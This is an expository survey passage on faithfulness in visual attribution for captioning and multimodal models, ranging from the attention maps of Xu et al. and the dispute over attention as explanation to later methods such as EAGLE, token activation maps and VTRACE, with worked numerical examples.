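Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, constrain the explainer so that it is less able to produce a plausible but unfaithful map. They work with multimodal models, large language models that also take images. To remove a region, they set the model's attention to that region's visual tokens to zero, which avoids painting over it. Their explainer predicts the effect of removing a region from the model's attention weights, using one learned coefficient for each attention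 head, or 1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Training took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the explainer's predictions scored 0.72 on a measure of how well they matched the effects of actual removals, compared with 0.40 for plain attention weights and 0.31 for random numbers. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.71 but took about 2.6 seconds for every ten tokens generated, compared with 0.024 seconds for the explainer.

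## Attention as explanation: the captioning model of Xu et al.

A captioning model with attention assigns a weight to every image location before it generates each word, so it produces a heat map without the extra computation that gradients, relevance rules and masks require. Xu and colleagues overlaid these weights on photographs and offered the pictures as a way to interpret their model.

### From image locations to the next word

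Xu and colleagues used VGG-19, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, as the encoder and left it unchanged. Its last convolutional layer converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 512 features each. The decoder therefore receives 196 feature vectors, $a_1$ to $a_{196}$.

The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one word to the next. Let $h_{t-1}$ be its state after the previous word. A small network, $f_{\text{att}}$, uses that state to score each location, and a softmax turns the 196 scores into attention weights:

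$$e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(a_i, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}$$

The decoder uses the weights to combine the feature vectors into a single context vector:

$$z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\,a_i$$

The LSTM computes its new state $h_t$ from the context vector, the old state and the previous word $y_{t-1}$. The output layer then assigns a probability to each of 10,000 words:

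$$p(y_t) \propto \exp\big(L_o(E y_{t-1} + L_h h_t + L_z z_t)\big)$$

Here $E$ and the three $L$s are learned matrices. The decoder repeats the procedure with new weights for the next word.

Suppose an image has only two locations, one with snow and one with a bear, and their scores are 0.85 and 0. Since $e^{0.85}$ is about 2.34, the attention weights are 0.7 for the snow and 0.3 for the bear.

### Soft and hard attention

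Taking the weighted average is called soft attention. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the attention network together with the decoder. The training data contain only photographs and captions, with no labels showing which part of a photograph each word describes.

Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities and draws a single location, whose feature vector becomes the context vector. In the example, the decoder would receive the snow's features 70% of the time and the bear's features 30% of the time. A random draw has no derivative, so Xu and colleagues trained this version with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. Alongside the ordinary gradient, it changes the network's parameters $W$ in the direction

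$$\big(\log p(y \mid s) - b\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p(s)}{\partial W}$$

where $s$ is the sequence of sampled locations, $y$ is the correct caption and $b$ is a running average of earlier log-probabilities. If the sampled locations made the correct caption more probable than usual, the rule makes them more likely to come up again. Such estimates are noisy. To steady them, the researchers rewarded more even probabilities and, half of the time, used the weighted average in place of the sampled location.

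Xu et al. show that soft attention approximates the average result of hard attention. The approximation can be rough. Suppose the attention weights are 0.7 for the snow and 0.3 for the bear. The snow's features add 0 to the score of the word "bear", the bear's features add 5, and the only other word has a score of 0. Soft attention gives "bear" a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Hard attention gives "bear" a probability of 0.50 after drawing the snow and 0.99 after drawing the bear, or 0.65 on average.

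### The spreading penalty and the gate

For soft attention, Xu and colleagues added a penalty to the training error:

$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

It is meant to bring the total weight of each location, summed over the whole caption, close to 1. A ten-word caption has a total weight of only 10 to divide among 196 locations, so the target is out of reach. Writing $A_i$ for the total at location $i$ and $C$ for the number of words, and expanding the square, shows what the penalty does instead:

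$$\sum_i (1 - A_i)^2 = 196 - 2C + \sum_i A_i^2$$

Only the last term depends on the weights, and it is smallest when every location has the same total. For ten words, the sum is 276 if all the weight falls on one location and 176.5 if the weight is spread evenly. The penalty improved the captions, but it makes the maps harder to interpret, since a location may have a large weight for a given word partly because training rewarded the model for covering the image.

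The soft version also has a gate, a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 that the decoder computes from its previous state. The gate scales the whole context vector, giving $z_t = \beta_t \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$. Xu and colleagues noticed that the weights $\alpha_{ti}$ emphasised objects more with the gate included. The heat map shows only these weights, which add up to 1 whatever the gate's value. If the gate is 0.1 for "of" and 0.9 for "bear", the map for "of" can therefore be as bright as the map for "bear", even though the image features entered at a ninth of the strength.

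### The pictures and the results of 2015

Four pooling layers in the encoder each halve the width of the grid, so neighboring cells are 16 pixels apart in the photograph. To draw a map, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid of weights by a factor of 16 and blurred the result with a Gaussian filter. These steps produce the soft outlines in the published pictures.

Xu et al. evaluated the captions on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, each with at least five human captions. BLEU-4 measures how many of a caption's sequences of up to four words also occur in the human captions, and METEOR compares words more flexibly, for instance by accepting synonyms.

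| | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 24.3 | 23.90 |
| Hard attention | 25.0 | 23.04 |
| *Show and Tell* | 24.6 | not given |
| Log-bilinear model | 24.3 | 20.03 |

These were state-of-the-art results in 2015. The last two systems have no attention, but they also differ from the new model in other ways, and *Show and Tell* combined several networks and used a different split of the data. The results table does not include the new model without attention, so it cannot show how much attention contributed. Xu and colleagues suspected that the gain in METEOR came partly from the training penalties and from using features of an earlier layer.

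*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) provides a closer comparison. On COCO, two models without attention had BLEU-4 scores of 28.6 and 29.5, and one with attention had 30.6. Attention helped, but a decoder without it scored nearly as well.

Xu and colleagues based their case for interpretability on chosen examples. In some, the bright area covered the object that the word named. Others showed captions with mistakes, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand" and "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". They wrote that the learned alignments "correspond very strongly with human intuition" and that the maps help people see why a mistake occurred. They did not test these explanations of mistakes, for example by covering the bright region and checking whether the wrong word disappeared.

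### Weight and contribution

A location with a large weight may still contribute little to the word's score. In the example, the snow has a weight of 0.7 and features that add 0 to the score of "bear", so it contributes $0.7 \times 0 = 0$. The bear has a weight of 0.3 and features that add 5, so it contributes $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$. The heat map is brightest on the snow, although only the bear contributes to the score.

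The output layer of Xu and colleagues allows the same calculation for a real caption, because the context vector enters the word scores linearly. If $u_w$ is the row of $L_o L_z$ that belongs to word $w$, location $i$ adds

$$\beta_t\,\alpha_{ti}\,u_w^\top a_i$$

to that word's score. The heat map shows only the second of these factors. The last factor can be negative, in which case the location counts against the word, and a larger weight makes it count more. The factor also changes from word to word, while the weights are the same for every candidate. A single map therefore cannot show why the decoder chose "bear" over "dog".

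Research on text models led to similar corrections. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports a 2019 finding by Serrano and Smith that combining each attention weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. In the example with two locations, the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights are 0 and 5, so multiplying weight by derivative gives the contributions exactly. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions another correction, which accounts for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

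The formula covers only the context vector's direct effect on the word scores. The context vector also affects them nonlinearly through the LSTM's state $h_t$.

### Overlapping locations and the decoder's memory

A bright cell may also contain information from elsewhere in the photograph. Xu and colleagues noted that the image areas that feed the 196 cells are "highly overlapping". In VGG-19, sixteen 3 by 3 convolutions and four pooling layers precede the grid, so each cell depends on an area 252 pixels wide. That is wider than the photograph, although nearby pixels usually have the most influence.

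The decoder also has information that the current weights do not select. Xu and colleagues computed its initial memory from the average of all 196 feature vectors, so it receives some information about the whole image before the first attention map exists. Every later context vector also feeds into the memory. The decoder may produce "bear" because of features it received two words earlier, whatever the map for "bear" shows. Hard attention has the same problem, because a single selected cell can reflect much of the photograph and the memory holds further information. This weakens, for captioning models, the suggestion in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) that models that select a few inputs are more transparent because only those inputs can be responsible for the output.

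The decoder can also use the language of the caption to predict a word. The standard examples, from *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), are "sign" after "a red stop" and "phone" after "cell", which a decoder can predict without the image. Ordinary attention must still distribute a total weight of 1 over the image at such words. In the maps that Lu and colleagues show for "of", the weight spread to the edges and corners of the photograph.

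They therefore gave the decoder a vector computed from its own memory, called the visual sentinel, as an alternative to the image. The sentinel is included in the same softmax as the image locations, and the weight left for the image shows how visual a word is. That weight was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard". It was low for "of" and relatively low for "phone", even though a phone is visible. For "a", it was usually high at the start of a caption, where the decoder needs the image to tell one object from several, and much lower in "on a table". The captions also improved, with BLEU-4 on COCO rising from 30.4 to 33.2.

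The weights also depend on the decoder's state before it has chosen the word. *Faithful Attention Explainer* (2024) notes that they can land on the wrong region because that state contains only past words. In *Can Neural Image Captioning be Controlled via Forced Attention?*, Sadler, Scheffler and Schlangen (2019) show an example from a model similar to that of Xu and colleagues, which produced the caption "a dog is sitting on the sidewalk near a bike". At "bike", some of the weight lay on people in the background. It moved clearly to the bicycle only at the next step, when the decoder ended the sentence.

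### Comparing the maps with human annotation

In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) measured how well attention matches the objects described in captions, rather than relying on chosen examples. They used Flickr30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs for which annotators had drawn a box around the object that each noun phrase in a caption describes. The attention correctness of a word is the share of its attention weight that falls inside the box. The baseline is uniform attention, which scores the box's share of the image. For a phrase such as "a group of people", they used the highest score among its words.

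They first made the model of Xu and colleagues reproduce the human captions for 1,000 test photographs, which gave 14,566 phrases. They then let it write its own captions and kept the 909 phrases that matched one in a human caption. They also trained a second version with supervision, adding to the training error

$$-\sum_i r_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$$

for every word with a box, where $r_{ti}$ spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the box. This term is smallest when the attention weights do the same.

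| | Uniform weights | Trained on captions only | Trained with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| The model's own captions | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Small objects in its own captions | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Large objects in its own captions | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The ordinary model did better than uniform weights, especially on small objects, so the published examples were not due to chance alone. But with the human captions, 62% of the weight fell outside the box. Taking the highest value in each phrase also favours learned maps over uniform ones, because uniform maps have the same value at every word. Liu and colleagues found, however, that using the average did not change their main conclusion. The higher values for the model's own captions come from phrases that it got right.

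Lu and colleagues got a similar result in another test, where they drew boxes from their attention maps. The overlap with the annotated boxes averaged 0.36 without the sentinel and 0.37 with it, below the 0.5 that the ImageNet competition required.

Supervision improved the captions slightly, raising BLEU-4 from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO. COCO has labelled object outlines but no links from words to objects, so Liu and colleagues matched its caption words to labels by similarity of meaning, such as "boy" to "person". The gains in BLEU-4 suggest that the weights have some effect on the words.

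Liu and colleagues also divided the Flickr30k test photographs into three groups by attention correctness. BLEU-4 scores were 28.1 for the highest group, 26.1 for the middle and 25.4 for the lowest. They conclude that better attention goes with better captions, but simple photographs with one large object could produce the same pattern, since such objects are easy for attention to cover and easy to describe. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, 2019) found only a low correlation between caption quality and how closely the model's attention matched that of people describing the image.

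Like a low localisation error, high attention correctness is only weak evidence that a map is faithful.

### The dispute over attention in text models

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights are faithful in models that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most of their experiments used a bidirectional LSTM as the encoder, which processes a text in both directions, so its vector for each word also depends on the other words. They assumed that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should produce a different prediction.

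Jain and Wallace checked the first premise by comparing attention weights with gradients, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball. Comparing attention with the change in output when each word was removed gave similarly low values. With an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem lay in attaching weights to individual words when the underlying vectors mix many words together. They acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, but on average the gradients and the removal test agreed with each other much better than with attention.

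To test the second premise, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the largest weight fell on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, it was easy to find different weights that barely changed the output. The exception was medical notes that the model classified as describing diabetes. A few words seem to determine that classification, and moving the weight away from them changed the output.

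Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second premise, because weights can provide an explanation without providing the only one. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to one number, so many different weightings can give the same result. Similarly, if a photograph shows two bears and each would add 5 to the score of "bear" at full weight, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The bears contribute differently in the two cases, and each map describes its own case correctly.

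They also objected that the alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, while a trained network uses one component to compute the weights for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. On film reviews, a model with clearly different attention was as accurate as the original, but its weights could not differ from the original ones as much as the weights chosen text by text.

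Two further experiments tested whether the weights were useful. Fixing the weights at uniform values lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that results on the news articles could not settle the dispute, because the model hardly needed attention to classify them.

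They then gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned, 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with weights from the model trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore identify words that are informative about the diagnosis, but this does not show that the original model relied on those words. An outside expert could also pick informative words without knowing anything about the model.

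The remaining disagreement is largely about what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible to people, the existence of others doesn't count against attention. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their own results should worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation and expects attention to provide a single true one.

### Which premises carry over to captioning

Jain and Wallace attributed the poor agreement to the bidirectional LSTM, which mixes information across words. The same reason applies to captioning, because the convolutional encoder mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image. However, the correlations they measured cannot be assumed to hold for captioning, because they left sequence-generating models for future work.

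The premise that different attention weights can give the same output needs to be tested again on captioning models. A captioning model chooses among thousands of words, so changing the weights is more likely to change its output than in a yes-or-no classifier. But the model can also use its memory and the previous words to produce the right word without help from the current weights.

Translation models have the same two features. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed a German-English model's attention weights for one output word at a time so that they no longer favoured the same German word. They shuffled the weights, made them uniform or removed the largest one. For 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", at least one of these changes left the output word the same, compared with only 21% of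 content words. The figure for the marker that ends a sentence was 94%. These are minimum figures, since other weights might have preserved more words. If captioning is similar, attention maps for "of" explain very little, and maps for nouns are more likely to matter.

Sadler and colleagues replaced a captioning model's attention weights with fixed ones that favoured an annotated box, and generated 117,798 captions. Of these, 89% differed from the model's normal caption in at least one word, so the weights affect the output. But only 53% differed from the caption the model produced with uniform weights. The caption named the category of the boxed object in 28.6% of cases. When the normal caption had not mentioned that category, the new caption named it in 9.0% of cases, or 21.4% if words with a similar meaning count.

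Sadler and colleagues' intervention shifted attention only moderately toward the box. They set cells inside the box to 1 and the others to 0, then applied a softmax, so a cell inside had only 2.7 times the weight of a cell outside. For a box that covers a quarter of the grid, this puts 48% of the weight inside, compared with 25% for uniform weights. Stronger weights made the captions worse. The low figures therefore do not show that a decoder can ignore attention tightly focused on an object.

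Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model computed applies to both interventions. The objection is weaker when the goal is to learn what the weights do in this particular network, because changing a cause and observing the effect is a standard way to find out. Their question of whether a model needs attention applies fully to captioning, where the answer varies from word to word, as the visual sentinel showed.

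Recent papers on language models tend to treat attention as partial evidence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument but removes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. Attention to the word in the instruction was almost the same whether the model avoided the word (0.012) or used it (0.011). The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

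According to *Order in the Court*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should defend attention as an explanation when methods designed to measure importance already exist. In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) adapted such methods to captioning models with attention. For each word of a caption, their maps separate the pixels that support the word from those that oppose it, and also show the influence of the preceding words.

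## Attributing the words of a caption to the image

Explaining why a captioning model wrote a particular word means explaining the word's probability, given the image and the words already written:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the image and $y_t$ is word number $t$. A classifier's score depends only on the picture, but this probability can come from the picture, the preceding text or both.

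Two hypothetical captioning models have each written "a woman holding a" and continue with "clock". In the first, the habit model, "clock" followed this phrase so often in the training captions that the phrase alone gives the word a score of 3, while the only other candidate scores 0. A clock in the photograph adds 1. The probability of "clock" is then 0.98 with the clock and 0.95 without it, so the model would write "clock" even if the photograph showed none. In the second, the evidence model, the phrase adds nothing and a clock in the photograph adds 4, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.98. A heat map rescaled to a maximum of 1 can show the same bright clock for both models, although the photograph hardly affects the habit model's choice.

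The preceding words also carry information about the image. The model may have written "holding" because of the woman's raised hand, and "holding" then makes "clock" more likely. Most methods keep the preceding words fixed, so they miss this indirect influence.

### Methods for early captioning models

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning model without attention by differentiating the log probability of the caption. This is the sum of the words' log probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients and gives one map for the whole sentence. Differentiating one word's log probability gives a map for that word. With two candidate words, the gradient of a word's log probability, $\log p$, is $(1 - p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores. At a probability of 0.98, this factor is 0.02 in both the habit model and the evidence model.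 A word the model is sure of therefore adds little to the map for the sentence, whatever the reason for the certainty.

Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, asked whether a model writes "woman" because it recognised a woman or because "a woman" is a likely way to start a sentence. Their method also works without attention. It gives the model the features of one image region, removes all the others and records the new probability $q_i$ of the word. The information lost by keeping only region $i$ is

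$$\text{Loss}(t, i, w) = \log \frac{1}{q_i(y_t = w)}$$

and the regions with the smallest loss become the brightest. For a phrase such as "a small boy", the method adds up the losses of its words.

The raw losses can distinguish the habit model from the evidence model. Both models have a loss of 0.02 for the clock, but the loss for every other region is 0.05 in the habit model and 0.69 in the evidence model. The published maps rescale the losses to run from 0 to 1, which makes the two cases identical. Ramanishka and colleagues noticed this effect in words such as "a" and "is", whose maps can look concentrated only because of the rescaling.

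On the annotated noun phrases of Flickr30k, the map's brightest point fell inside the right box for 50.1% of phrases, compared with 49.2% for always choosing the centre of the photograph. The method did better than the centre baseline for animals (69.0% against 59.9%) but worse for people (60.1% against 64.7%), who tend to stand in the middle. It scored 0.473 on attention correctness, the share of a map that falls inside the box, ahead of the 0.433 that Liu and colleagues reached by training attention with boxes. The maps could also give clues to why a caption was wrong. For a video captioned "a woman is skating on the snow", the map for "skating" highlighted the snow and largely left out the skier.

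### Relevance for pixels and preceding words

Sun and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to distribute the score of the chosen word backwards through the decoder. At the attention step, they treated the weights as fixed numbers and passed relevance only to the features that the weights combine. A location with irrelevant features therefore receives almost no relevance, even if its weight is large. The procedure also passes relevance back through the decoder's memory to earlier steps, which the attention map for the current word leaves out. It does not explain why the decoder gave a location a large weight.

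They compared the result with attention on COCO photographs by covering the 20 most relevant patches of 8 by 8 pixels, less than 3% of the image, and generating a new caption. Across 9,645 object words, relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM made the word disappear more often than attention did. Some of this advantage may come from resolution, because attention has only one value for every block of 16 by 16 pixels. In classifiers, guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class, so its success here suggests that a method might do well on this test by finding prominent objects without explaining the choice of word.

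To test the relevance scores for text, Sun and colleagues deleted the three most relevant preceding words and recomputed the probability of the word being explained. Deleting the words chosen by relevance propagation lowered the probability more often, and by more, than deleting random words or those chosen by gradient methods. An attention map over the image can't be compared this way because it doesn't score the preceding words.

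Relevance propagation also matched or exceeded attention in how much of the map fell inside the object's box, except in a model with eight attention heads. For that model, the researchers counted only the head that best matched the box for each word. One of the heads therefore often locates the object, but a user without the box would not know which one.

One study of hallucinated objects, which a caption names but the image does not contain, used the 20 most frequent object words in Flickr30k captions. The model used these words correctly 1,027 times and wrongly 715 times. For many wrong words, the relevance map contained more negative values, which suggests that the word came from the text. But when the model called a yellow frisbee a banana, the frisbee had positive relevance, so that mistake came from the image.

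To measure the difference, they reduced each map to a single number, such as its 5% quantile, which is low when some pixels strongly oppose the word. They then calculated the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random correct word has a higher number than a random hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5. Relevance propagation did best at 0.602, compared with 0.594 for Grad-CAM and 0.560 for attention. Without any explanation method, the weight the model gave to the image rather than to its visual sentinel (Lu and colleagues' non-visual alternative) reached 0.601. None of these measures detects hallucinated words well enough to be useful. A single number may not catch both kinds of mistake, since the frisbee had strong support in the image.

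The relevance scores were more useful in training. Sun and colleagues amplified the features that supported a word, weakened those that opposed it and fine-tuned the model on the resulting predictions. On Flickr30k, the average precision of frequent object words rose by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points across eight models. On COCO the changes were mixed, and measures of the whole caption did not improve.

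### What changes in a multimodal model

In a multimodal model, an encoder turns image patches into visual tokens, and a language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the prompt. Dozens of layers, each with many attention heads, then mix image and text, so no single set of weights corresponds to the map of Xu and colleagues. A word in the answer can also come from the prompt, since "What is the woman holding?" makes some answers more likely than others even without the image. A word can consist of several tokens, and an answer may come after hundreds of tokens of written reasoning. An explanation therefore has to specify which output tokens it covers and whether it divides credit among only the visual tokens or all the inputs.

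### The gradient of the model's uncertainty

A close relative of the 2013 saliency map appeared in April 2026. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, compute the entropy of the next token's distribution, which is high when the model is undecided:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y), \qquad s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial H}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of visual token $i$ and $s_i$ is its brightness in the map. This method differentiates the uncertainty with respect to visual tokens and takes the length of each token's gradient, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a class score with respect to pixels. Like the older map, it discards signs, so evidence for and against an answer looks the same.

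With two candidate words, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial v_i} = p(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}\;\frac{\partial (S_1 - S_2)}{\partial v_i}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores of the two words and $p$ is the probability of the first. The factor in front is about −0.08 at $p = 0.98$ and exactly zero at $p = 0.5$. An even split between two words therefore produces a blank map, because entropy is then at its maximum. Exact ties are rare, but the formula shows that a large gradient marks regions where a small change would alter the uncertainty, and that a very uncertain model need not have one.

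Gröpl and colleagues use the map to find evidence. They smooth it, cut out the two strongest regions and give the model these close-ups with the full image. They repeat this while the map becomes more concentrated. On V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution images, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 from 57.6% to 73.3%. ViCrop, which can select its crop from attention, reached 61.8%. On questions about text in photographs, the highlighted regions overlapped the annotated boxes by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.14 for ViCrop.

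The choice of entropy matters little, since differentiating the log probability of the most likely token instead also gave 73.3% on V\* and came within about half a percentage point of the entropy results on three other tests. The researchers take the gradient at the first token of the answer, because gradients at later tokens depend increasingly on what the model has already written. They tested question answering but not captioning, where this dependence is the main difficulty.

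The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the regions contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the model relied on them for its original answer. If the model answers wrongly from the full image and correctly with the close-up, the map has located what the model should have used, which may not be what caused the mistake.

### Reading words from visual tokens

Inside a language model, the last step before the softmax multiplies a hidden state, the vector for one position in the sequence, by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token activation map, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this matrix to the visual tokens. As Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, describe the basic calculation, visual token $i$ receives the score

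$$a_i(t) = \left[W_U\, z_i\right]_{k_t}$$

where $z_i$ is its hidden state, $W_U$ is the vocabulary matrix and $k_t$ is the row for the word under study. A patch is bright for "clock" if its hidden state would give "clock" a high score.

Earlier words interfere with this reading. The map for "clock" may also light up the face that led to "woman", so the token activation map includes a step to suppress such overlap. Liang and colleagues refine that step by averaging the maps of the preceding tokens into a context map $\hat{A}$ and subtracting the multiple of it that best fits the word's own map $A$:

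$$R = A - \beta \hat{A}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle A, \hat{A} \rangle}{\langle \hat{A}, \hat{A} \rangle}$$

Suppose the map for "clock" is $(2, 1, 3)$ for the face, the hand and the clock, and the context map is $(2, 0, 1)$. Then $\beta = 7/5$ and the remainder is $(-0.8, 1, 1.6)$. Setting negative values to zero removes the face and leaves the hand and the clock.

They also resize or pad the image in several ways and average the resulting maps. This puts the patch boundaries in different places each time. On COCO captions written by Qwen2-VL-2B, the two changes raised a score for how well the maps overlap the named objects from 39.1 to 44.5.

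Subtraction can also remove real evidence. In "a round clock", the same pixels may support both words, and subtracting the map for "round" from the map for "clock" would then dim the clock. To limit this, Liang and colleagues give more weight in the context map to preceding tokens whose predicted words differ most from those predicted at the current position.

A more basic objection is that the score measures how closely a patch's hidden state resembles a word, not how much the patch contributed to the caption. If the hidden states come from the last layer, changing them could not affect the next word, because no later layer passes information between tokens. The map can still be informative, since a patch whose final hidden state resembles "clock" probably contained evidence of a clock in earlier layers. But that is a correlation, and it may be weaker in some models.

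### Searching for compact regions

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, test regions directly. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into about 64 regions that follow edges and colours. For a set $S$ of regions from the full set $V$, it adds up two quantities:

$$F(S) = p(y_t \mid S) + \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

The first term is high if the set is sufficient for the word, and the second is high if the set is necessary. Dabkowski and Gal's objective for masks combines the same two aims. EAGLE starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ most, with the prompt and the preceding words fixed. It evaluates 2,080 sets to rank 64 regions, but needs only the model's output probabilities. It can also explain a phrase or a whole caption by summing over the tokens.

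For the habit model, $F$ is 1.03 for the clock and 0.97 for any other region. For the evidence model, the values are 1.48 and 0.52. The ranking is the same, so Chen and colleagues add a separate score for how much a word depends on the image. They add regions in the order found, record the probability $p_r$ after each of the $n$ steps, and calculate

$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \left(p_r - \min_{1 \le j \le n} p_j\right)$$

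A word that depends only on the language should keep the same probability as regions of the image are restored, and so score zero. This score is preferred to a comparison between the full image and no image because the probability can rise and then fall along the way.

However, the formula takes its minimum only over images with at least one region. If the clock fits into a single region, the search adds that region first, the probability is 0.98 from then on, and both models score zero. Including the empty image would give an average excess of 0.03 for the habit model and 0.48 for the evidence model. Unlike the formula in the main text, the algorithm in the supplement sums how far each probability falls below the maximum. The two versions can rank words in opposite orders. For example, the probabilities 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 score 2.1 by the main formula and 0.7 by the supplement's, while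 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 score 0.7 and 2.1.

The regions themselves have better support. This table gives the share of object words in COCO captions for which the brightest point of the map lay on the object's outline or inside it:

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM (gradients) | 12% | 14% | 22% |
| Token activation map | 14% | 41% | 47% |
| IGOS++ (optimised mask) | 56% | 60% | 52% |
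| EAGLE | 78% | 74% | 78% |

EAGLE also did best when the researchers restored or removed regions and tracked the word's probability, but its search optimises almost exactly this measure. Its agreement with the outlines is more independent evidence that the search finds objects. The token activation map did much worse on LLaVA-1.5, as one would expect if hidden states match words less closely in some models. But it took about 2 to 5 seconds per explanation, while EAGLE took 283 to 436 seconds.

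Chen and colleagues also examined wrong answers about whether an object was present, searching for the regions whose removal made the correct answer more likely. LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. InternVL3.5 had missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised the spoon once they removed the fork's head. Such a result is easy to check by seeing whether the edited image changes the model's answer.

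### Following evidence through written reasoning

When a model reasons in words before it answers, the answer may depend mostly on those words. An attribution that holds the words fixed then misses the influence that image regions had through them. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example in which a police officer's cap influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path through the words raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to second.

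The VTRACE method, published in September 2026, first builds a matrix $W$ of direct contributions. For every pair of tokens, it takes what the earlier token adds to the later one through attention and subtracts the average for image tokens or for text tokens. It then measures how far the result points in the same direction as the total update to the later token, keeps the positive part and averages over the layers. The matrix $\hat{W}$ is $W$ divided by its largest entry.

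The product of the entries along a path measures the path's strength. Powers of the matrix add up all the paths of a given length, and the sum over all lengths has a closed form:

$$R = \gamma \hat{W} + \gamma^2 \hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. The sum is finite because every step leads to a later token. Suppose the cap contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.8 to "badge", and "badge" contributes 0.5 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the cap's total is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, five times its direct contribution.

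A final step makes image and text comparable. Yuan and colleagues blank out the image, the prompt or both, and measure the fall in the log probability of the response. If the falls are 1, 3 and 5 respectively, the image's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(1 + 5 - 3) = 1.5$ and the prompt's is 3.5. VTRACE then scales the image tokens' attributions so that they sum to $1.5/5 = 30\%$ of the total. The words the model has generated stay in place, so this split between image and prompt does not measure language habit in the sense of the clock example.

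In tests on six sets of visual reasoning questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the image patches that VTRACE ranked highest reduced the probability of the response faster than removing the top patches from any of seven other methods. Restoring them also recovered the probability faster. Most of the benefit came from the indirect paths. When image and text were ranked together, leaving out those paths lowered the score for restoring tokens from 0.610 to 0.470, while leaving out the scaling step lowered it only to 0.602. Attributing a whole response took about 0.26 seconds.

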